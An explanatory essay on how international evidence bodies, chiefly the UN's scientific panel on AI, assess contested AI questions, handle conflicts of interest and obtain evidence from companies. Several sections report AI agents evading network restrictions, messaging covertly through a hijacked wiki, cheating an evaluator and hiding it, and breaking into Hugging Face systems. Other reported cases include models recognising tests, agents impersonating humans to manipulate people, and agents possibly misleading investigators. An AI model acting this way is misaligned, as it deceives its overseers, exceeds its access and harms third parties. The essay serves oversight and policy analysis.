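# How international evidence bodies handle contested technical questions about AI

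## Two ways to settle technical disputes, and the bodies that now assess AI

International evidence bodies collect, weigh and summarise research for governments but don't make the decisions themselves. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Several now deal with artificial intelligence: a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, an expert report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a network of government institutes that test AI models, a panel of experts under the European Union's AI Act, and part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Governments and AI companies disagree about what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and how they affect work and society, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Evidence bodies try to give them all the same account of the facts to start from.

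### The dispute over control of AI agents

One current disagreement is whether people can keep control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human supervision. In September 2026, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) issued a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which describes what happened between May and July 2026 with agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

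The episode supports two interpretations. Perhaps OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and better test environments would solve the problem. Or perhaps present training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to break safety instructions knowingly, in which case better test environments may work only until an agent can understand them and plan around them. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel calls the security lapse the default interpretation and the fault in training the graver concern. The distinction matters because a company can repair its own test environments, while a fault in the training method would give regulators a reason to intervene in how every company builds agents.

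Competing-claims governance is rule-making in which each party brings its own experts and findings, and bargaining, votes or tribunals decide between them. Much of the early reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion took this form. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists what followed: questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other laboratories, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, is also a party to the argument, having ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It thinks a global catastrophe could come within one to ten years. OpenAI engaged two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the model had behaved. *What We Knew Would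 Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that METR's review would be brief, would answer a specific set of questions and would not look for root causes, as METR itself had made clear. Legislators voting on the Sanders bill must decide whom to believe, and their vote will settle the matter even if the parties never agree on what happened.

Science-based governance is rule-making that starts from a common assessment of the evidence, which experts produce under agreed procedures. The UN AI Panel's brief is an attempt at such an assessment. The panel's 40 members, who come from all regions of the world, drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and the wider research literature. They defined loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. They separated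 what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and found that stopping this incident does not demonstrate that people will keep control of such agents. They gave no probability, date or recommendation. A government that wants strict rules and one that wants none could both accept that finding and still vote differently.

The case for working this way is that many policy disputes start as disagreements about facts. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at a February 2026 session covered in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) that people often disagree about a solution because they don't share an understanding of the problem. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, gave the example of employment. Someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs will look to a universal basic income, while someone who expects it to change jobs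 will look to retraining.

Employment also shows how a common assessment can give opposing sides the same evidence to discuss. A trade union could cite US data showing that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. An employers' federation could answer with Danish data showing effects near zero. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented both results and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the results could also differ if the researchers measured different groups of workers.

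At the same February session, Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, said that AI researchers often disagree about what to expect and even about how to interpret existing results, perhaps more than climate scientists do. When they disagree, a shared assessment can describe the disagreement but not resolve it.

Real institutions mix the two models. The UN AI Panel describes METR's investigation as independent, but OpenAI brought METR in, so the shared assessment relies partly on evidence that one party to the dispute arranged. In the other direction, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, works with foreign counterparts on common methods of measurement. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, promises that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in those discussions and also for gold-standard measurement science.

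### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) proposes three criteria for judging whether an assessment can influence decisions. An assessment is credible when its evidence and arguments meet scientific standards. It is relevant (the paper's term is "salient") when it answers questions that decision-makers face, in time for them to use the answer. It is legitimate when the parties regard the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values and interests.

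Cash and colleagues also observed that efforts to raise one of these qualities usually lower the others. The UN AI Panel, for example, published its brief as an "advance unedited version" less than ten weeks after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly in New York. Another six months of checking would have made the brief harder to fault but much less useful.

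Broad membership can also limit a panel's expertise. The General Assembly allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality. According to the Panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A panel with members in proportion to those shares would probably know more about the most advanced systems, but most governments would have little reason to trust it. Recommendations involve a similar trade-off. A minister may want a plain recommendation above all, but a body that gives one risks losing the support of every government that opposes the policy.

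Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls the balance between these needs a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He thinks institutions that fail to manage it lose authority and wither.

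### Questions that science cannot answer

Even a perfect evidence body could not settle some disputes. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but cannot answer with it. His best-known example is whether a very low dose of radiation raises the rate of mutations in mice. This is a question of fact, and an experiment to answer it is easy to describe, but experimenters would need about eight billion mice to detect, with 95% confidence, the tiny effect that theory predicts.

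The argument about AI agents includes questions on both sides of Weinberg's line. Investigators can establish from logs whether an agent bypassed a network restriction, and experimenters can measure how often a given model evades a given safeguard in a given test. No experiment can settle how likely people are to permanently lose control of AI agents within ten years, though this too sounds like a question of fact. Many of the agents in question do not exist yet, there are no past cases on record from which to calculate a rate, and a fully realistic trial could itself cause the loss of control. AI also adds a difficulty that Weinberg's example of experiments on mice did not have. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI models may recognise when someone is testing them and may hold back dangerous capabilities during the test, so even a long run of clean results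 would leave doubt about how they behave elsewhere.

This explains why the Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, though it added that the uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The 80,000 Hours estimate of one to ten years is a judgement, perhaps a good one, of a kind the Panel chose not to make. Bengio himself thinks a sufficiently severe risk deserves policymakers' attention even without proof, and he compares it with climate tipping points. A reader could accept every finding in the brief and still reject that view, because it concerns how to act under uncertainty.

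Other open questions may be answerable with more data. The Panel cannot yet say whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, but several more years of good statistics might show whether they do. Calling for more research is sensible for questions like this, but it does harm when data cannot answer the question, because it postpones the decision.

### How the UN AI Panel came about

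The proposal for the Panel came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General convened in October 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The report first recommended an independent scientific panel, citing as precedents the IPCC and the UN committee that has long assessed the effects of atomic radiation. The panel would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on new risks or significant gaps in governance.

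Governments committed to creating the panel that same month, in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. They took another eleven months to agree on its terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, gave the Panel a narrower task than the experts had proposed. It dropped the quarterly digests, left thematic briefs to the Panel's discretion, and omitted any reference to gaps in governance.

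In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members from the Secretary-General's list, this time by a vote and over the objection of the United States. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Panel had less than five months to prepare a report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. Its *Preliminary Report*, launched on 1 July, covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. It describes the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. On agents, it says that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. Hugging Face reported its intrusion about two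 weeks after the launch. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### What the Panel may and may not do

The Panel synthesises existing research and runs no experiments. The Assembly gave it no power to demand documents from a company or a state. It must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly, and it adds thematic briefs on single issues when it sees a need. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". No UN organ reviews or approves its findings, whereas member governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

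Reports by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they may inform a choice but not recommend one. The Panel followed this rule fairly closely in its September brief, which reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems and offered their methods as options. It was less strict in its preliminary report, where it wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is hard to read as anything but advice. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Many governments would agree with both statements, but one that did not could fairly complain that the Panel had broken this rule.

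The Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which excludes military AI. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, many subjects have both military and non-military sides, and the Panel can assess only the latter. Its preliminary report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a remote attacker crash a machine. The Panel can assess what such a skill means for criminals and for the companies that defend against them, but not what it means for an army. Similarly, it discusses the misuse of chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors but not military programmes. A state worried mainly about a rival's military use of AI will therefore find little help in the Panel's work.

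The UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue the mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### The other bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the Panel and narrower in scope, covering mainly the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio also chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated the members of the advisory panel for the February 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026). The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy.

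China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and keeps the focus on measurement, on which governments can cooperate without first agreeing how large the dangers are.

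Of the bodies covered here, only the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a formal route to enforcement. Its experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model. The OECD mainly keeps records, in a policy database that covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points submit entries and OECD analysts update them, as they did in May 2026 with the entry *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

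| Body | Who appoints | What it produces | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 | Annual report and thematic briefs | None over states or companies |
| *International AI Safety Report* | States and international organisations nominate the advisory panel; Bengio chairs | Reports on general-purpose AI | None; endorses no policy |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine states and the EU take part through their own institutes | Shared methods and open questions in AI evaluation | None as a network |
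| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | European Commission | Advice to the AI Office and national authorities | Qualified alerts, on which the Commission can act |
| OECD | Member governments direct it; national contact points supply policy entries | Policy database and AI incident monitor | No binding powers |

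## Who sits on the panels, who appoints them and who pays

The UN AI Panel cannot make anyone accept its findings, so its influence depends on whether governments trust the people who write them. Much of the argument about the Panel in its first year has concerned how its members were chosen, who employs them and who funds their work.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

Under the General Assembly's resolution, Secretary-General António Guterres had to find candidates through a public call. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that most members attended two or three meetings a week, according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts'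 *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A university or a large company can spare a senior researcher for this much unpaid work more easily than a small organisation can.

Anyone could apply, but at least one government screened its applicants first. In Algeria, the University of Jijel's *Call for applications* passed on a request for at least seven candidates from each regional conference of universities by 20 October. The ministry was to validate the candidates before they filled in the UN's online form. No Algerian is on the Panel, so the screening did not affect its membership, but other governments could screen applicants at the next call.

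Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an independent review, the Inquirer reported. He had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The affiliation limit stops a single company or university from dominating, but no rule limits the share of members from industry overall. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

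The Assembly appointed all 40 members in a single vote, with 117 states in favour and 2 against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The US representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. The complaint was partly fair, because the UN's public account gives the criteria and the number of applicants but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against geography or why they preferred one candidate to another. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert over what it considered a conflict of interest. Because states voted on the whole list, a government had little chance to act on a complaint about one person.

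Governments tightened the rules on members' interests while they negotiated the resolution. A draft that the UN General Assembly considered in June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. It did not limit how many members could come from one country or employer, or require donations to be public. The next draft, from the United Nations (2025), made disclosure compulsory but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived", which had made clear that candidates should report even the appearance of a conflict. The final text from the UN General Assembly covers financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date throughout their three-year terms. Candidates had to include disclosures in their nominations, but the text does not require them to be published, or specify who should judge them or when a member should stay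 out of a discussion.

### The dispute over the role of governments

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, wrote in a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that they wanted more say in nominating experts and a light channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance. He wrote that the Global North "fervently opposed" any such channel.

A country with no large AI company and few AI researchers has little influence over the technology except through bodies like the UN. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect. But a process that gives those governments a say would also give one to any government that wants to soften a finding.

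The two sides did agree that the Panel should be free of influence from large technology companies. They also wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, because of how its agencies behave. Oweke describes agencies that compete for a shrinking pool of donations and so fight over mandates, lobby governments for wording that favours them and give self-serving advice on procedure.

They could not agree on much more than that, and Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. The resolution does not explain how the Panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest, and a bureau applies them. The Global North succeeded in keeping governments out of the UN AI Panel's work, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs,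 who are themselves Panel members, have to both decide and apply the rules.

### Donors and staff

The resolution required the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within existing resources" and invited states, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, provided that these were made public. AI companies may therefore fund the Panel openly. The Panel thanked four donors in its preliminary report, none of them an AI company. They were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group.

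The report acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without these four. It gives no amounts and doesn't separate money from help in kind. In April, the Panel settled the structure of its first report at a three-day meeting in Madrid. In June, Bengio asked the Assembly for continued funding for in-person meetings. A body that has to ask for its travel money is vulnerable, because a donor who dislikes one report can decline to pay for the next.

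Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on many UN agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, under its head, Amandeep Singh Gill. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. To protect the Panel's independence, they answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The report describes no such arrangement for the rapporteurs. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

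### The charges of conflicts of interest

Oweke's most specific charge is that four of the 40 members work primarily for large US technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies two members with such posts. Joëlle Barral is a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. A senior director at a company that builds frontier models has a closer interest in the Panel's findings on those models than a scientist who works on humanitarian uses, though both depend on their employers for a salary. Oweke's count leaves out any members who work for technology companies outside the United States.

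At the June briefing, the European Union's representative asked the co-chairs how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and how it stops those organisations from seeing internal deliberations. Ressa replied that companies and governments naturally watch the Panel closely, and that this is healthy. She distinguished such interest from interference, which the Panel guards against through continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, defined roles for support staff and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents.

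These precautions are sensible and answer the question about access fairly well, but they don't let an outsider check anything. The UN received members' disclosures with their nominations, and Ressa said that members openly discuss concerns over undue influence among themselves, but the public sees neither the disclosures nor the discussions. Guterres had already assured the UN press audience that all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. As UN experts on mission, members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that does little about a researcher who honestly shares the assumptions of the company that employs them.

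A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests and did not disclose any conditions attached to the donations. They added that this was not evidence of capture. They noted that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN's public account of the Panel mentions the duty to disclose, but no committee to review disclosures and no rule on when a member must withdraw. The Panel's co-chair has described safeguards aloud, but the public record contains no conflict-of-interest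 policy or rules of procedure to check them against.

Tucker and colleagues also raised an interest unrelated to salaries. The preliminary report gives much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use. Tucker and colleagues think this mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but want the Panel to explain how it ranks topics. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and the resolution covers professional interests as well as financial ones. Almost anyone qualified to assess catastrophic risk from AI has already taken some view of it, so a panel that tried to exclude people with such commitments would lose most of its expertise. It can instead publish the commitments and balance them.

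The critics also have relevant interests, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the funders the article criticizes. Readers do not yet have comparable information about the Panel's members.

In September 2026, the month of the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems it assesses. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not bar people who have them, so the acknowledgement is not an admission that anyone broke the rules.

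How serious the charge is depends on the kind of tie. An investor in an AI company gains if the company grows, while someone who gave it a charitable grant may have no financial stake. Some funders might want governments to take AI risk more seriously, which could push an assessment against the company's commercial interest. Published declarations of grants, shares and past funders would let readers see which of these applies. Without them, only one side in the dispute between Ahmed and the Panel's defenders has that information.

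### How much affiliation changes conclusions

Medical researchers have measured whether authors with industry ties reach different conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They recorded whether each review concluded that passive smoking is harmful, and whether its authors had received tobacco-industry funding or taken part in activities the industry sponsored. Two assessors scored each review's quality without knowing who had written it.

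Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%). Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion, and it multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" verdict by about 88. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16 to 477, because so few affiliated authors concluded that there was harm, but even a 16-fold increase in the odds is very large.

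The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. The distinction hardly matters to a body choosing its members, since affiliation would predict the conclusion in either case.

Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, the network that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions.

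Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. These findings suggest that good quality control does not make affiliation irrelevant. A company can run a careful trial and still gain an advantage by comparing its product with a weak treatment.

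An evidence body writes reviews, so the tobacco study is closer to its work than the drug trials are. A reviewer decides which studies to include and how to weigh them, and a preference can influence each decision. But tobacco is an extreme case, because the industry organised many of the reviews to defend its product. The tobacco reviewers also worked alone or in small groups, whereas four company employees on the UN AI Panel have 36 colleagues who can object. I expect any effect on the UN panel to be much smaller than in the tobacco reviews or on a panel drawn mostly from industry.

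Neither study covers AI, where ties to industry extend well beyond employees. Oweke notes that companies fund much of AI research, which shifts its focus towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. An academic whose laboratory depends on company grants or computing power may have as much at stake as a company employee, but a count of primary employers would not show this.

### Three ways to use experts with interests

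United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. Older bodies have tried to do this in different ways.

Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors, and a bureau elected by the governments makes the selection. Governments find it harder to dismiss a report when their own nominees helped to write it, and the system reaches experts in countries that an open call might miss. But a government can pass over a scientist it finds inconvenient. Government nomination doesn't keep industry out either, since scientists from oil companies have served as IPCC authors. In the UN negotiations, the developing countries wanted to move towards roughly this model.

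The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Experts with a relevant conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists" and answer questions, but they cannot draft the text that interprets the cancer data or vote on the classification. The rule covers ties to campaign groups as well as companies. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, Christopher Portier was an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund. The rule keeps people with declared conflicts out of the vote, but they include some of the people who know most about a substance, and affected companies can complain about their exclusion.

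Experts on the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act should be independent of any provider of AI systems, and their declarations of interest should be public, according to the recital reproduced by Springlex (2025). This strictness makes sense because the panel supports enforcement, partly through its alerts to the AI Office, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. An employee of one AI company should not help to trigger an investigation of a competitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) similarly proposed that the UN panel have a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have excluded Barral and Tadesse, and probably some researchers at state laboratories.

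By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel deliberately includes engineers from companies that make or use the ozone-destroying chemicals that the 1987 treaty phased out. These engineers know whether a substitute works in a real factory and what it costs, which few academics could tell the treaty's members. In the early years, engineers from electronics companies helped find ways to clean circuit boards without ozone-destroying solvents. But a company's engineer may exaggerate the difficulty of a change that would hurt the company, or favour a substitute that it sells.

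The treaty limits that risk by having separate panels assess the state of the ozone layer and the effects of its loss. The engineers therefore judge what industry can replace, but not how much harm its products do. Members of the technology panel also publish declarations of interest.

Like the ozone engineers' panel, the UN AI Panel gives company employees full membership, but it has neither of these protections. Its members chose among seven working groups based on where they thought they could contribute most, and anyone could attend any group's meetings. Company employees can therefore help assess both what AI systems can do and how dangerous their employers' products are. The Panel could change this without a new resolution by publishing members' declarations and having company employees advise on the risks of their employers' systems without helping to decide the findings.

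## Getting evidence from AI companies

AI companies hold the models, the logs of what those models do and most of the test results, so stricter rules on members' interests would not give the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI better evidence. The panel's preliminary report states that the private sector produced 91% of notable new AI models in 2025, so private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they define that level themselves and nobody outside verifies it.

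The Panel describes an "information asymmetry" between AI companies and society. Companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Makers of drugs and aircraft must satisfy independent assessors. Without something similar for AI, the Panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on risk management in frontier AI development, argues that secrecy makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to tell whether the safety measures a company reports reduce the main risks.

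### Why test results can mislead

Even complete test results would leave doubts. Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. If the answers are public, a model may memorise them during training and score well without being able to solve similar problems. To prevent this, testers increasingly keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

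Benchmarks also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish between very capable models. Harder replacements soon become too easy as well. The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared even its hardest tier saturated in September.

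Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but testers can't rule out that it does.

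Most of the remedies the Panel lists would require companies to give investigators more access. Investigators can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, if the company provides it, but the text is useful evidence only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. They can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to detect dishonesty, but for closed models only the developer has that data. They could also track how a model behaves with real users after release, but they would need usage records, and AI companies have no common standard for analysing those records while protecting users' privacy.

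### Company reports and legal duties

Much of the public evidence comes from reports that companies publish when they release a model. The company chooses what to test and what to include. Outsiders need the underlying data to check the report, but the company can refuse to share it.

Such voluntary practice may still have some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in an industry. A company that ignored a voluntary standard, such as NIST's risk management framework, might therefore have to explain why in court. This gives companies a reason to document their precautions, but only if they expect to be sued.

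California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required some disclosure since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

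The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions during a test of hacking skill, which was not designed to provoke deception, so their behaviour may count as the kind of deception described. But a company could plausibly argue that a break-in at one firm does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

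The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to check AI companies. Providers of general-purpose models must give the AI Office technical documentation on request, and those whose models pose a systemic risk must also report serious incidents. The European Commission can require access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. But officials must protect trade secrets, so what they learn does not automatically reach the UN AI Panel. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face incident only internally, so the Act may not cover that model.

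### Government testers and outside evaluators

Government institutes can test a model themselves, sometimes before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute does this under voluntary agreements with companies. A company can refuse access, limit testing time or withhold the internal data needed for a deeper examination. The institute designs its own tests and publishes some of the results, including the 96% figure. Several governments now also test models together.

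These tests can cause incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a security evaluation at the institute in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute published an incident report on the evaluation.

METR had much deeper access when it examined the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI set the limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It could not query the main model involved, which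 OpenAI said it had deactivated.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

More worryingly, the investigators admit in a footnote to the report that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But any evaluator will feel it as long as companies can refuse future requests.

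METR got more data from OpenAI by asking for it. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their improvised message board.

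A team of three could not read all this in six days, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but Wijk and colleagues expect that these checks missed other mistakes.

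### Incident reports and employees

The victim of an attack can publish evidence without the developer's permission. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

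If no outsider notices an incident, the developer decides whether to disclose it. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages while they worked on tasks. Moody writes that the public learned of this only around the start of September 2026, though OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier.

The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, but these can include only what someone reveals. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its brief on the Hugging Face incident that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging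 pattern, which is a good reason to pool such records.

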